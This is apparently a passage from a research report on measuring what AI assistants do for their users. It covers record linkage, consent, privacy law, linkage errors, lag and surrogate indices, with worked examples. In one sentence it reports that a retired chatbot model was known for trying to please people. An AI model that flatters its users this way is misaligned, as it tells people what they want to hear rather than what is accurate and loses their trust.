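Flattery is unlikely to explain these reports, because it should have made struggling owners more optimistic, but they reported lower earnings. Better bookkeeping with the assistant's help is a more serious possibility, though it probably doesn't explain the result either. An owner who starts recording every expense may discover costs that earlier answers left out, and report a lower profit without earning less. But the surveys showed no clear change in management practices, which included record-keeping.

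Tax records might have been a poor substitute for owners' answers if most small businesses are unregistered, as they are in Indonesia. Researchers could instead ask some owners for permission to compare their answers with mobile-payment records or suppliers' invoices. Even a small sample would show whether owners with the assistant make different errors from owners without it.

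## How are records joined to AI use, and what do consent and privacy law allow?

Checking a Kenyan entrepreneur's answers against mobile-payment records requires knowing both that she used the assistant and which account is hers. Most studies face this problem. The assistant's developer has records of who used it and what they asked, while schools, hospitals and employers have records of who passed an exam, recovered or kept a job. Neither side can measure whether the assistant helped without the other's records, and privacy law restricts what they can share.

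A few organizations hold records of both AI use and outcomes. Alibaba could study its customer service agents because it ran both the assistant and the service. Banks can also see which firms pay for AI and how much money those firms take in. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) searched the accounts of 4.6 million firms for payments to more than 500 AI tools, and found that 12% of firms paid for generative AI in 2025. The bank could use the same accounts to examine whether revenue changed after a firm's first payment. But payment records miss free tools, software that a firm built itself and AI features inside other programs, which means that many apparent non-users would be using AI too.

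### Four ways to find out who used AI

The simplest way to link records to AI use is to choose at random who gets the assistant. Researchers then need only a list of who was in which group, which they can join to the records without seeing any conversations. In the Sichuan trial, Chen and colleagues needed the chatbot's logs to estimate the effect of using it, but not to estimate the effect of offering it. But somebody has to set up the trial before everyone has the assistant, and the effect of offering it shrinks if few people use it.

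Researchers can also ask people whether they use AI and link their answers to official registers, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. This method works for any assistant and includes non-users, but people may forget or hide their use. In OpenAI's *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), for example, the economist David Deming says Harvard undergraduates were sheepish when he asked whether they used AI, but told him that 80%, 90% or all of their friends did.

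When researchers have people's writing, they can check it for signs of AI, as the studies of court complaints did. This requires no cooperation from users or developers, but detectors miss some AI users and flag some human writing as AI.

Surveys, payments and text detectors all put some people in the wrong group, which shrinks the difference between users and non-users:

observed difference = (share of real users among apparent users − share of real users among apparent non-users) × true difference

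If 90% of the people a detector flags used AI, and 30% of the people it doesn't flag also did, comparing the two groups' outcomes shows only 60% of the true difference between users and non-users. This assumes that the misclassified people are otherwise typical, which is doubtful when the detector mainly catches careless users.

The remaining option is to match the developer's usage logs to the institution's records. The logs are the most informative source because they show how much people used the assistant and for what, but they are also the most sensitive. They cover only one company's product, so a person missing from them may be using a competitor's.

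### Matching ChatGPT users to their jobs

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard University joined usage logs to data on employment and education. They used a *data clean room*, which lets analysts work with joined data without access to individual records.

Researchers studying ChatGPT use removed personal details from about 1.1 million conversations, then had language models sort the messages by topic and purpose. The researchers saw the resulting categories but never the messages. HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* reports that, for the analysis of jobs and education, an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that these queries returned results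 only for groups of at least 100 users.

The study found that educated users in highly paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. It did not test whether ChatGPT helped them, because occupation and education describe who the users are, and the sample included only users. A clean room that also held later earnings for both users and non-users could support such a test.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, came closer to measuring outcomes by linking customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces, to the financial accounts of American public companies. They matched customers to stock-market symbols using a hand-checked list and a language model. They excluded 117 of the 534 matched companies because 50 had no usable accounts and 67 had started using the product after their latest available accounts. That left 417 adopters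 to compare with 11,784 unmatched companies.

The adopters were larger and more valuable than the other companies, and they spent relatively more on research. Because of these differences, simply comparing the two groups' later profits would reveal little about ChatGPT's effect. Some of the unmatched companies probably used other AI products, which the researchers warn could make adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are. All five researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

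A project in Estonia combines chat logs with random assignment. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes software that scores students' de-identified conversations and can add exam results or attendance supplied by schools. The software is being tested with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial with Stanford University and OpenAI that uses chat logs and standardized tests, according to Apolitical. OpenAI wants to use such measurements to improve its models, which would make the measurements less independent.

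### Exact and probabilistic matching

Joining two files is easy when both contain the same personal number. *Linking health survey data with health insurance data* describes a Belgian project that used the national register number, and recommends using such an identifier wherever one exists. Chatbot accounts rarely contain one. The chatbot's developer may have a name and an email address, while a hospital has a name, a date of birth and a home address.

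*Exact matching* links two records only if all the chosen details are identical. A record for Katherine O'Neill and one for Kate ONeill stay separate even if they have the same date of birth.

*Probabilistic matching* weighs the evidence instead. For each detail that agrees, the computer calculates

weight of agreement = share of true matches that agree ÷ share of other pairs that agree

Suppose recorded sex agrees in 98% of true matches and 50% of other pairs of records. Agreement then only about doubles the odds of a match. If date of birth agrees in 97% of true matches but only one in 20,000 other pairs, agreement multiplies the odds by about 19,000. Disagreement lowers the odds in the same way. The computer multiplies these factors together, assuming that the details are independent, and links pairs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more true matches but also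 creates more false ones.

In *Dude, Where's My Treatment Effect?*, Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches using Oregon court records. The records already identified each person by number, so the researchers knew which matches were correct. They varied the share of true matches whose details differed between the files, for example because of a typing error. The table shows the total error, which is the missed-match rate plus the false-match rate.

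| True matches with a discrepancy | Exact matching | Probabilistic, with people checking difficult pairs | Probabilistic, trained on many known matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 18.3% | 11.6% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 14.8% |

Exact matching, which researchers often choose because it seems cautious, avoided false matches in these court files but missed every pair with a discrepancy. Probabilistic matching found many of those pairs, and its average false-match rate never exceeded 0.6%. The trained version of probabilistic matching needs data in which the true matches are already known. A developer that has only names and email addresses would probably get less accurate matches, because the court files also contained dates of birth.

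### What linkage errors cost

In many studies the link itself is the outcome. Researchers search hospital records for everyone in a trial, count those they find as admitted and count the rest as not admitted. Let *p* be the true share of people admitted, *m* the share of admitted people whose record the search misses, and *f* the share of other people whom it wrongly joins to somebody else's admission. The observed share is

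observed share = (1 − *m*) × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*) × *p*

If both groups in the trial have the same error rates, the first *f* disappears when researchers subtract one group from the other:

observed effect = (1 − *m* − *f*) × true effect

With *m* at 0.20 and *f* at 0.02, the observed effect is 78% of the true one. If an assistant reduces admissions from 30% to 20%, the recorded rate falls from 25.4% to 17.6%, or 7.8 points instead of 10.

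The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size. If the variance of the outcome stays about the same, the trial needs

1 ÷ 0.78² ≈ 1.64

times as many people. A trial designed for 1,000 people would need about 1,640.

Tahamont and colleagues derive the same formula and work through an example. A trial of 500 people, half of whom would have the outcome without the programme, has a 20% chance of missing an effect that changes this share by a quarter. With a total linkage error of 20%, the chance of missing it rises to nearly 40%. They estimate that increasing the trial to 750 people would bring it back to 20%. The formula gives a similar number, 500 ÷ 0.8², or about 780. The small difference may arise because they plotted only a few sample sizes, including 500, 750 and 1,000, and because the variance changes somewhat when errors change the recorded share.

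Researchers cannot detect this problem from the share of people linked. If they find hospital records for 18% of a trial's participants, they cannot tell whether only 18% were admitted or whether more were and the search missed some. They need a sample in which the true matches are known, such as patients who have confirmed their own hospital number. They can then correct the size of the observed effect by dividing it by 1 − *m* − *f*, but the margin of error grows by the same factor, so the trial still needs more people.

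This correction is harder for researchers who receive files that someone else has joined, because they may know little about the errors. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data* (2025) develops methods for estimating treatment effects in that situation.

### When errors differ between groups

Equal errors hide part of a real effect, but unequal errors can create an effect that does not exist. Suppose an assistant has no influence on hospital admissions, and 30% of people in both groups are admitted. People who sign up for the assistant give their full name and date of birth, so the search misses only 10% of their admissions. The researchers have less information about the comparison group and miss 20%. With a false-match rate of 2% in both groups, the records show

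| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| True share admitted | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Admissions missed | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded share admitted | 28.4% | 25.4% |

The assistant appears to raise the share of its users who go to hospital by 3 percentage points. If the outcome were graduation, the same matching errors would make a useless tutor look effective. Adding participants would not help, because it would shrink the margin of error without reducing the false 3-point effect. Researchers can avoid these errors by collecting the same details from everyone before assigning the groups, and by matching everyone's names to the records without knowing who had the assistant.

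Some groups are also harder to match. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* found that women were less likely than men to be matched correctly, probably because more of them change their surname when they marry. Of the people the method did not link correctly, 64.7% had completely different surnames in the two files. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* says that errors particularly affect ethnic minorities, immigrants, people with unstable housing, and very young or old patients, whose details are more often missing or inconsistent.

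Random assignment puts similar numbers of people whose records the search often misses in each group, so the missing records don't create a false effect, but they can still distort the average. If an assistant mainly helps recent immigrants and the search misses half of their records, the measured benefit will shrink more than the overall error rate implies.

### People who are missing from the records

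Even perfect matching misses outcomes that the available records don't cover. A patient may use another hospital, a student may move abroad, a cleaner paid in cash may not appear on any payroll, and some people never reach the institution at all. Feeney and colleagues point out that many administrative databases cover nearly everyone relevant to a study, including people who would not answer a survey. That is true of a national tax register, for the income it covers, but not of one hospital's files.

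A missing record is especially misleading when the outcome is a harm, because it can look like good health, as with the return visits in Sichuan. Suppose 1,000 people have a health assistant and 1,000 don't, and 100 in each group need emergency care. The assistant recommends a hospital across town, so 30 of its users go there, compared with 10 people in the other group. The local hospital records 70 emergencies among users and 90 among non-users. Researchers using only those records would report a 22% reduction, although nobody's health had changed.

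When a record is of something good, such as a job, a missing record makes a person look worse off than they are. Payroll data can make somebody who started a business look unemployed, and a school can count a pupil who moved away as a dropout.

Researchers should check whether a person could have appeared in the records before counting a missing record as an outcome. Insurance membership, a school roll or registration with a local doctor can show that the person was still covered on a given date. Researchers can then distinguish "covered, with no admission" from "not covered". If more people leave coverage in one group than in the other, researchers need to follow up those who left, as the Kenyan clinic trial did by phone.

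Weighting can also help when some records cannot be linked. *Improving our understanding of the social determinants of mental health* joined mental health records in England to the 2011 census. The researchers had information about every patient, including those they could not find in the census, so they could give more weight to linked patients who resembled the unlinked ones. If a study links only half as many young men as it should, each one it links can count twice. This works only if the linked and unlinked young men are alike in whatever affects the outcome.

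### Who refuses consent?

Studies lose more people when they ask permission to link records, sometimes most of them. In *Linking Evidence-Based Program Participant Data with Medicare Data*, researchers asked people who had taken part in American health programmes for older adults for permission to match them to their insurance records, and fewer than half agreed. Those who agreed may have been sicker and used more medical care than the rest, so their records could overstate costs for the whole group.

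*Consenting to health record linkage* (Knies, Burton and Sala, 2012) found a different pattern in a long-running British household survey. Men, people aged 16 to 24 and people living in England were more likely to agree to have their health records linked. Consent did not depend on health or social and economic position, but people who had recently seen their family doctor were less likely to give it. The populations and requests differed between the studies, and there is no general rule for correcting results that come only from people who consent.

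Consent also seems to depend on how researchers ask. Consent rates were higher in British studies that had followed people from birth than in household surveys, according to *Analysis of four studies in a comparative framework reveals*. *Consent to data linkage in a large online epidemiological survey* found that young Australian women's decisions were related to privacy concerns, and suggests that explaining the process more clearly and offering a desirable incentive may raise consent.

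These studies asked about medical or other official records, and a request to include chatbot conversations could put off different people. Someone who used the chatbot to discuss an affair, a debt or suicidal thoughts has more reason to refuse than someone who used it for recipes, so the missing conversations may be those in which the assistant did the most good or the most harm. Researchers who only need to know who was offered the assistant should not ask for the conversations.

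In a trial, it is safest to ask for consent before assigning participants to groups. Refusals then make the participants less typical of the public, but the two groups remain comparable. If researchers ask afterwards, people who liked the assistant may agree more readily, which would bias the comparison in its favour. The researchers running the credit-bureau trial in personal finance courses should therefore report consent rates separately for class sections with and without the AI exercises.

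### Privacy law in the United States

In the United States, the privacy rules for health data depend on who holds the data. The HIPAA Privacy Rule covers health insurers, most health care providers and companies that handle patient data for them. It does not normally cover the developer of a chatbot that people use on their own, even if they tell it their diagnosis. Consumer protection and state privacy laws may still apply to the developer.

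Under HIPAA, a hospital can give researchers identifiable records if the patients sign an authorization or a review board waives that requirement. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the research could not practicably be done without both the waiver and the identifiable records.

A third route is a *limited data set*, which a hospital can share under a written agreement. It may include dates, towns and postal codes, but not the names, email addresses, phone numbers or account numbers a developer would need to find its users. Fully de-identified records also lack these details. It is usually easier to send the hospital a list of participants and have it find their records and return the outcomes without names. The developer or researchers still need a lawful way to share the list.

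FERPA, the federal law on education records, covers schools and universities that receive funds from the US Department of Education. They normally need written consent before they disclose identifiable records. Parents give this consent until the student turns 18 or enters higher education, after which the student gives it. One exception allows a school to share records with an organization that is conducting a study for the school on how to improve teaching. The two must sign an agreement that limits the use of the data and requires the organization to destroy it afterwards. A study of an AI tutor could qualify if the school commissioned it, but a developer's own market research would not.

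FERPA also lets schools attach a code to de-identified records so that education researchers can match records from the same source, such as one pupil's marks in different years. The code is not meant for matching those marks to a chatbot account, so a study that links the two needs consent or another exception.

### Privacy law in Europe and Britain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both the developer and the institution, and each needs a legal basis, such as consent, for its part of the work. Article 5 generally treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which an organization first collected the data. Article 9 gives extra protection to information about health, religion, sexuality and some other subjects, but permits its use for research where European or national law provides suitable safeguards. Many conversations with an assistant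 include such information, even when the product is unrelated to these subjects.

The GDPR still applies to data in which codes replace names if somebody can reasonably trace the codes back to people. National rules also differ. Denmark allows important statistical and scientific research on its registers without asking each person for consent, which is one reason it can support studies that would be very difficult elsewhere.

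The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, should make health records easier to use across the EU. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and analyse the data in a secure environment, from which they can take only anonymous results. The permitted purposes include testing and evaluating AI systems used in health care. Applicants can ask to add their own data, such as a list of people offered an AI assistant. People's records will be included unless they opt out, so fewer people should be missing from the data than if researchers had to ask for consent. The regulation took effect in March 2025, but its main rules on research access do not apply until March 2029.

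Britain has its own version of the GDPR and separate legal routes to different kinds of records. The Digital Economy Act 2017 allows public authorities to provide de-identified data to accredited researchers for projects in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority accredits the researchers, the projects and the organizations that process the data. A study of wages or schooling could use this route, with an accredited organization matching the records before the researchers see any data.

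The 2017 Act's research power does not cover health and adult social care bodies. Researchers in England and Wales who need identifiable patient records usually need consent or approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which lifts the duty of confidentiality for a particular project. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research under data protection law. An AI developer could therefore qualify, but it would still need whatever approval the records require.

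### Why removing names from conversations is not enough

Conversations with an AI can contain more personal detail than hospital records, which consist mostly of dates and codes. A user may mention the date of an eviction hearing, the landlord's name and a child's illness. Anyone with the court docket could then identify the family, even if the user's name had been deleted from the conversation.

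Chatbot accounts are often easy to trace. Wang and Shafiq (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, point out that chatbots often reserve features such as chat history for people who log in, which ties what they say about their health, money and relationships to a name and email address. Logs are therefore easiest to match for people with accounts, while those who use a chatbot without signing in may be impossible to find.

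*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that 13 general-purpose chatbot platforms leaked conversations to outside companies. Eleven of them also leaked the user's email address, and eight sent both to the same company. Some chatbots for health and legal advice passed on users' exact words, including messages about anxiety and immigration status. Someone who has read about these leaks may reasonably refuse to let a developer exchange data with their doctor, even for a careful study.

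### What technical safeguards protect and cost

Two organizations can match people without exchanging names. Each applies the same secret formula to its identifiers, such as email addresses, and sends the resulting codes to a trusted third party, which compares them. In the simplest version, a single typo produces a completely different code, so this version misses matches just as other exact matching does. More tolerant methods, such as the Bayesian one that linked men more accurately than women, can work with scrambled identifiers that contain errors.

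After the match, a secure room prevents researchers from copying or browsing the records. It may also prevent them from checking suspicious matches or trying an analysis that nobody approved in advance. Someone with access has to check the matching for them, preferably someone who does not work for the developer.

Operators of secure rooms usually release only totals for groups, but these can still reveal information about individuals. If a researcher learns how many people in a group of 101 lost their jobs, and then how many of a particular 100 of them did, the difference shows whether the remaining person lost theirs. Operators therefore have to control which combinations of totals a researcher can request, as well as the size of each group.

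*Differential privacy* addresses this problem by adding random noise to the results. It guarantees that including or excluding any one person changes the probability of any possible result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. For a single count, the standard method adds noise whose typical size is

noise ≈ 1.4 ÷ ε

With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 and the noise is about 14 people. That is 0.14 percentage points in a group of 10,000, less than the ordinary sampling error of most outcomes, but 14 points in a group of 100, enough to hide almost any effect an assistant might have. Each further question weakens the protection, so researchers must ask fewer questions or accept noisier answers. *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn's Labor Market Insights at Scale* (2020) describes how LinkedIn uses such methods to publish job-market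 statistics, and acknowledges the need to balance privacy against usefulness.

These safeguards work much better for common outcomes, such as exam marks and wages, than for rare harms. The search of Danish psychiatric notes found 11 patients whose delusions a chatbot might have worsened. A clean room that reported only groups of 100 or more would have returned no result for them, and adding noise of 14 people to the count would have made 11 cases indistinguishable from none. Someone with authorized access still has to read the notes to find harms like these.

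## How long do records take, and can early signs stand in for late ones?

Researchers with permission to link records still have to wait for them. *Lag* is the time between the assistance and when researchers can read its outcome in a record. It is a particular problem for studies of AI, because companies often replace their models before the records are ready.

### Where the time goes

Lag has four parts:

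lag = time for the outcome to occur + time to record it + time to release the record + time to analyse it

A pupil who learns fractions from an AI tutor in October may not take a test until May. The school district may release the scores in autumn, and researchers may need another year to analyse and publish them.

In the Kenyan clinic trial, waiting for outcomes took up little of the time between enrolment and publication. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and followed each one for 14 days, so the last follow-up period ended on 30 July. The journal received their paper on 16 December and accepted it on 2 June 2026. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced its publication on 26 June, 14 months after the first patient enrolled. An earlier measure of patients' health would have saved two weeks at most.

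Rare outcomes take longer to study because researchers need more people to detect a difference. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people. At the original trial's pace, the same 16 clinics would need more than three years to enrol them.

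Lag also differs between records about the same people. Humlum and Vestergaard published their Danish results in March 2026 using pay records up to December 2024, but the company accounts they used ended in 2022. Researchers can shorten the last part of the lag by publishing drafts. The first version of the Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, appeared in May 2025, about five months after the second survey.

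### Results for models that companies have replaced

The Kenyan tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, four months before the trial's results appeared (OpenAI, 2026). The newer GPT-5.1 models followed on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Other companies could still use GPT-4o in their own software, but it will shut down on 14 January 2027, according to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. By October 2026, OpenAI was recommending its GPT-6 models to developers.

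Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. How much of a result carries over to newer models depends on what caused it. Findings about people and institutions should last longer than findings about the quality of the advice. Clinical officers in Kenya fully followed few of the tool's red alerts, and the panel of doctors judged their response unjustified in 72% of the cases it reviewed. A better model would advise the same busy officers, so better advice alone might change little. Similarly, a better reading tutor will not help pupils who use it for two minutes a week.

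A newer model could still change how people behave. One clinical officer told Michigan Public she found the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time. If that share rose, officers might pay more attention to the alerts. We can therefore learn little about later models from a null result that came from poor advice. Favourable results can also go out of date, for example if a new tutor gives answers instead of asking questions as the old one did.

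Researchers can check part of this without another trial. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release de-identified notes from the trial along with the tool's responses. Researchers could give the same notes to a newer model and ask doctors to compare its advice with the tool's, much as Chen and colleagues gave the Sichuan patients' messages to six other models. This could show within weeks whether the advice had improved, but not whether officers would follow it.

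Researchers also need to know exactly which model they are studying. OpenAI offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. A year-long study that used this name could test several models without the researchers noticing. Agweyu and colleagues avoided the problem by specifying the May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

### Unfinished cases

Researchers who want recent results may analyse their data before every case has ended, which can bias the comparison with earlier years. Shah and Levy illustrate this with an imaginary court in which half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18. The table applies their example to data that end in December 2025.

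| Cases filed in | Cases that have ended | Average length of ended cases | Share that ended within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | All | 12 months | 50% |
| January 2025 | Only the 6-month cases | 6 months | 50% |
| October 2025 | None | No data | Not yet known |

Nothing about the court has changed, but the average length of its finished cases falls from 12 months to 6. A researcher might wrongly credit AI with making the court twice as fast.

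Shah and Levy's remedy is to give every case the same follow-up window of *W* days. They leave out cases filed less than *W* days before the data end, then calculate

share resolved by day *t* = retained cases that ended by day *t* ÷ all retained cases

for any *t* up to *W*. Unfinished cases remain in the denominator, so the slow ones still count. In the table, this share is 50% for both January groups.

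A longer window *W* shows how more of the slow cases end, but it excludes more of the recent cases, in which people are most likely to have used AI. Shah and Levy chose 180 days for their main results and also tried 90, 270 and 365. With this correction, they found that self-represented cases were ending about as quickly as in 2015–2019. But if AI helped somebody keep a case going for a year and win a good settlement, the 180-day outcome figures would not include that settlement.

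The same bias can affect other records. A study of how quickly AI users find work would make recent job seekers look too successful if it counted only people who had already found a job.

### How a surrogate index works

A follow-up window cannot capture outcomes that have not happened yet, such as a student's earnings ten years from now. Researchers can instead use a *surrogate*, an early measure that predicts the later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

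Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. Suppose a university gives an AI tutor to a random half of its students and wants to know how it will affect their earnings. The method has three steps:

1. Use older records of former students to learn how early measures, such as grades, predicted later earnings.
2. Apply that relationship to the early measures of each student in the experiment. The predicted earnings are the student's *surrogate index*.
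3. Subtract the average prediction for students without the tutor from the average for students with it.

In the simplest case, with one surrogate and a straight-line relationship, this amounts to

predicted effect = effect on the surrogate × change in the late outcome per unit of the surrogate

The first number comes from the experiment and the second from the older data. With several surrogates, researchers add up the products.

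The prediction equals the true effect under three assumptions. Let *W* be whether a person had the assistant, *S* the early measures, *Y* the late outcome, *X* the person's background and *P* the dataset the person comes from (older records or experiment). The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

1. *Unconfoundedness*: *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X* in the experiment, where 1 and 0 stand for the results with and without the assistant. Among people with the same background, who gets the assistant is unrelated to how they would do with or without it. Random assignment ensures this.
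2. *Surrogacy*: *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X* in the experiment. Once we know a person's early measures and background, knowing whether they had the assistant does not help to predict the late outcome.
3. *Comparability*: *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. People with the same early measures and background have the same pattern of late outcomes in the older records and in the experiment.

A World Bank blog post gives the example of using Mexican social security data to predict the long-term effects of job training in Guatemala, a case in which comparability would be doubtful.

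*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways surrogacy can fail. The early measures may miss part of the effect, as when a tutor builds confidence that does not show up in grades. Or something unmeasured, such as motivation, may raise both grades and earnings. Better grades then appear to raise earnings more in the older data than they really do, so the index overestimates the benefit. In the worst case, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, the early measure improves while the late outcome gets worse.

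### A test with nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, the programme randomly assigned 4,405 people to receive its services and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, it raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers then acted as if they had only the first few quarters of Riverside data. They used records of 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over the full nine years. The table compares the resulting index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

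| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The index came close to the true effect of 6.4 points with six quarters of data, more than seven years early. It also predicted a $239 gain in quarterly earnings, compared with a true gain of $249. The naive estimates were much too high because the programme's effect faded.

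The result is encouraging, but the setting was favourable. The researchers used early employment to predict average employment over a period that included those same early quarters. Predicting earnings from grades is much harder. They could also check their predictions against the actual result, whereas a researcher who had only the first three quarters of data would have underestimated the effect by a third. The comparability assumption also failed their statistical test. People in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. The prediction still worked despite this small violation, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

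Technology companies use surrogates over much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compares decisions at Netflix based on a surrogate index, which uses two weeks of data, with decisions based on two months of data. The two-month results supported 79% of the changes that the index would have approved, but the index would have missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results supported.

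*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Most of the experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In one exception, people who were sent only Facebook's most relevant notifications spent less time on the site than the comparison group at first, but more after a year. The platforms mainly wanted to predict business outcomes such as continued use, and a surrogate that predicts whether people keep using a chatbot may not predict realized benefit.

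There is hardly any evidence of this kind for AI assistance. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that an earlier study of the Kenyan tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors might be a good surrogate for fewer treatment failures, but the later trial was too small to show whether they are.

### When the assistant produces the surrogate

An AI assistant can break the link between an early measure and a late outcome. Suppose older records show that students with grades 0.1 points higher went on to earn $300 more a year, or $3,000 per grade point. In a new experiment, an assistant raises average grades by 0.12 points. The surrogate index predicts that yearly earnings will rise by

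0.12 × $3,000 = $360

This estimate may be about right if the students learned more, but if the assistant wrote their coursework, they know no more than before and the true gain may be zero.

Surrogacy fails here because the same grade reflects less knowledge for students with the assistant than for those without it. Comparability fails too, because the students in the older records had no software that could write their essays. Yet the experiment may look sound, with random assignment, a clear rise in grades and even a small margin of error. Sigerson and colleagues warn that predictions from a surrogate index often look more precise than direct measurements of the late outcome, because the usual calculation leaves out the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

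The true gain might not be exactly zero, because employers who select graduates by their grades might hire more of the students who used the assistant, at the expense of other applicants. The error can also go the other way. If grading on a curve hides real learning, the index will predict no benefit.

Athey and colleagues suggest that using several surrogates can reduce this kind of problem. Suppose the older data show that each grade point in coursework predicts $1,000 in yearly earnings and each grade point in supervised exams predicts $2,000. If the assistant raises coursework grades by 0.12 points and leaves exam grades unchanged, the prediction falls to

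0.12 × $1,000 + 0 × $2,000 = $120

That is better than $360, but still $120 too high if the students learned nothing. Using the exams alone would give the right answer, zero. Adding a good surrogate to a bad one therefore reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

### Better surrogates and longer follow-up

Researchers should choose surrogates that the assistant cannot produce, such as a supervised exam, a nurse's blood pressure reading or a first payslip. They should also avoid measures that the developer has tried to improve directly. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60. If the platform starts sending notifications every 7 days, it can raise activity at 7 days without raising it at 60.

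Even a perfect exam might predict earnings differently now than it did in the older records, which come from people who started work before AI assistants were common. If AI now does some of the work that the exam tests, employers may value the same knowledge less, or more if people need it to check the AI's work. Either change would violate comparability, and only newer earnings data could reveal it.

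Researchers therefore need to follow at least some participants until the late outcome occurs. They can then test surrogacy by checking whether having had the assistant still predicts the outcome among people with the same early measures. When Athey and colleagues did this in Riverside with one quarter of early data, being in the programme still predicted an employment rate 5.2 points higher. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

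When administrative records cover everybody, researchers can often follow the whole group at little extra cost, provided they obtained permission at the start. A random subsample is more useful when the late outcome requires an interview or a medical examination. Following a fifth of the participants makes the margin of error about √5, or 2.2, times as large. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes an approach by Kallus and Mao that recovers some of that precision by also using the early measures of everyone else.

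### Keeping some users on an old model

A long study of one model is possible only if participants can keep using it. When a new model is released, the developer could keep a random group of users on the old one and move everyone else to the new one. Researchers could then complete the original study and compare the two models over the same period.

Users have to be assigned to models at random because people who choose to stay with an old model are unusual. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, and some had become attached to the model, which was known for trying to please people. Comparing this group with everyone else would mostly measure differences between the users.

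Keeping people on an old model also has drawbacks. If the new model gives safer medical advice, withholding it may be wrong. Participants may switch to a competitor's assistant, which would shrink the difference between the groups. A study may also depend on a model that its developer plans to shut down, though researchers can avoid this by using a model they can download and run themselves.

Researchers can also compare people who have no assistant with people who always have the latest version. Sigerson and colleagues point out that many long experiments already work this way, because companies update the product during the test. Such a study measures the effect of a series of models rather than of any single one. A school deciding whether to pay for an AI tutor for the next five years may find that more useful, since the tutor will change during that time. Researchers should still record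 the date of every update to check whether a change in the results followed a change in the model.

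## How can an assistant move a record without helping the user?

Even when researchers have linked the right records and waited long enough, they may find a change that left nobody better off. What they observe is a sum of three parts:

change in the record = realized benefit + indirect influence + change in recording

The first part is the change in the record that occurs because the user is better off, as when a student learns algebra and gets a higher mark. *Indirect influence* is any change the assistant causes in another way, as when it writes the student's coursework. The last part comes from whoever keeps the record, as when a hospital's coding software adds diagnoses to the same patients' files.

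A randomized trial removes the effect of a change in recording if the institution treats both groups' records the same way. But it cannot separate realized benefit from indirect influence, because the assistant causes both and only one group has the assistant.

### When every applicant has the assistant

Suppose a trial gives a job-search assistant to some applicants, and 26% of them get an interview within a month, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 6-point gain, 2 points come from applications that suit the jobs better, 3 from polished writing that screeners reward, and 1 from sending more applications.

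While few people have the assistant, its users gain all 6 points, but mostly at the expense of other applicants. A polished letter stands out only among less polished ones, and more applications do not increase the total number of interviews.

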